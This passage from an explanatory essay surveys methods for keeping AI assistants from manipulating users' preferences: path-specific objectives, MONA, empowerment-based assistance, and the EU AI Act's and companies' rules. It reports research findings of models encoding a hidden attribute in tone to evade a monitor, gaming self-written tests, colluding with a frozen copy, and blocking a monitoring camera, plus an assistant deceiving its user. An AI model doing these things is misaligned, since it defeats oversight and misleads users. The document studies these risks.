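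Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. They treated users' preferences, but not their loyalty, as delicate, so the recommender could still earn loyalty by serving people well. Preferences drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but they still drifted because accurate recommendations show people more of the same topic. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is safe only if the delicate part can withstand unintended side effects.

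The earlier penalty on preference shifts gave a recommender an incentive to keep people's tastes close to a baseline, while a path-specific objective gives it no incentive to influence them at all. Designers still have to estimate how the person would have developed under the default action. For effects over more than one step, experiments alone can't provide that estimate, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

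How much the method limits learning depends on what the designers class as delicate. If only a hiker's values are delicate, an assistant can still ask which boots she wants and benefit from her answer. If her beliefs are delicate too, the assistant would keep asking a question she can't answer instead of explaining what lugs are, because it gains nothing from an explanation that works by changing her beliefs.

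### Approval in advance

*MONA*, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, removes the motive for plans that take several steps. An agent in ordinary reinforcement learning maximises its present reward plus the rewards it can expect later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, replace the later rewards with an overseer's judgement of how useful the present action seems:

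ordinary training: r_now + expected later rewards
MONA: r_now + approval

The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer. Oberman's adviser would have no reason to cultivate reliance under such training, because a cultivating message costs approval at once and brings nothing in the same round. (An overseer who mistook cultivation for helpfulness could still reward it.)

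In one experiment, a language model had to rewrite invented loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decide on each one using only the rewritten version. The applications were designed so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, then based its decision on the tone. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality caught almost nothing. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could have without that information.

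In a second experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but wrote better programs, judged by tests it had never seen. The first two experiments had only two steps each, so they are limited evidence about an assistant that talks to someone for months. A third experiment used longer sequences in a simple grid, where MONA kept an agent from blocking the camera meant to monitor it.

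The approval has to come from a prediction, not from what happens afterwards. When the researchers based it on how a frozen copy of the model completed the loan task, the model learned to pass the nationality to the copy. Farquhar and colleagues therefore disagree with Liang and colleagues' use of ratings given after a simulated outcome. The two methods address different problems. Later ratings discourage a lie that is rewarded immediately. MONA doesn't, and it also leaves the agent a reason to flatter whoever approves its present action. However, it discourages the agent from arranging a good outcome in a way the overseer doesn't understand, which later ratings may reward.

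The main drawback of MONA is that an agent trained with it won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to find such a move. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because the risks it addresses were still small. The drawback may matter less for learning someone's values than for playing Go, since an overseer can usually see the point of asking a person whether she likes coffee. But the overseer might not approve an experiment whose purpose becomes clear only several steps later.

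### Widening options without asking what they are for

If learning what someone wants is dangerous, an assistant could try to help without learning it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an assistant to increase a person's empowerment, or how strongly her actions affect what happens next. The paper measures empowerment as mutual information, the number of bits her action reveals about the future.

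Suppose a woman uses each of four doors equally often. If each door leads to a different room, her choice of door gives 2 bits of information about where she ends up. If blocked corridors leave only two rooms within reach, with two doors leading to each, her choice gives 1 bit. An assistant that clears the corridors raises this to 2 bits without knowing which room she wants. The paper proves that a far-sighted assistant of this kind guarantees people a minimum average reward if their goals are spread evenly over everything they might want.

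The researchers tested the method in *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate people played the human cook. The table shows the average reward.

| Kitchen | Widens options | Infers rewards | Acts at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

The assistant that widened options did best in every kitchen. But the assistant that inferred rewards did only about as well as random actions in two kitchens and much worse than random in the third, so the results don't show that widening options beats a good method of learning what people want. The experiments also involved no real people.

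Such an assistant has less to use against someone because it has no model of her values, but it needs to see everything she does. It also has trouble with people who narrow their own options on purpose. A couple with a baby can take fewer kinds of holiday, so an assistant that cared only about their options would discourage them from having one. Settled habits are also a problem because the method measures what a person actually does. A woman who always uses the same door scores 0 bits, and the assistant could raise its score by disrupting her habit. A programmer could also change one sign in the method to make the assistant reduce someone's options.

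An assistant that empowers its user may also take power away from other people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) works out when this happens. One case is when the assistant controls a bottleneck, such as a corridor that only one person can use at a time. The assistant may keep the corridor free for its user all day, and it has no reason to consider anyone else waiting to use it.

An assistant can give people more options and still learn from what they choose. For example, a host can add coffee to the menu and notice whether his guest orders it. If he never learned from her choices, he would have to offer her the whole menu every afternoon. *Constructive Alignment* treats empowerment as a fallback for when an AI is unsure what a person wants, which seems more practical than making it the only goal.

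### What the rules forbid

Lawmakers and AI companies can't score every version of a person, so their rules forbid certain techniques instead. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead the person to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban applies even if the system's maker didn't intend the distortion. A second ban covers systems that cause such harm by exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

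The article has no separate category for inquiry. A host who adds coffee to a menu wouldn't breach it, because he doesn't impair anyone's judgement. The assistant that faked a GPU machine used a deceptive technique and changed what its user chose, but this left her half a point worse off in a minor choice. That is unlikely to count as significant harm, so the article would probably permit the trick. An adviser that gradually gets users to rely on it is a harder case. The Act's preamble includes harm that accumulates over time, but a regulator would have to trace that harm through thousands of messages, each harmless on its own.

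Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, limits manipulation even when it causes no harm. Under it, Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency, and should appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, that is a sign that something has gone wrong. This disclosure test separates inquiry from manipulation fairly well. A host can tell his guest that he is offering coffee to find out whether she likes it, and she can still choose freely. An assistant that has made up a machine would find its experiment harder to explain. Some honest experiments, such as shuffling search results, depend on people not knowing the details, but a company could disclose in general terms that it shuffles them.

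The constitution accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. This test works for someone who wants a piece of code and doesn't want to learn programming. It works less well if the relationship has changed what the person would say on reflection, as it had for Bob.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a document since reorganised that describes how the company wants its models to behave, judged influence by its purpose. They prohibited models from steering users in pursuit of the models' own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation, by concealing relevant facts or by selective emphasis. A model that asks questions to find out what a user wants is pursuing the user's agenda, so the rule allows the questions. The assistant with the fake GPU machine was also pursuing its user's agenda, so only a separate rule about honesty would stop it.

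Both companies' rules depend on a model judging its own influence correctly. But if a model treats harmful advice as good for the user, as Williams and colleagues' chatbots seemed to, it has no agenda of its own to detect and may be comfortable disclosing what it is doing.
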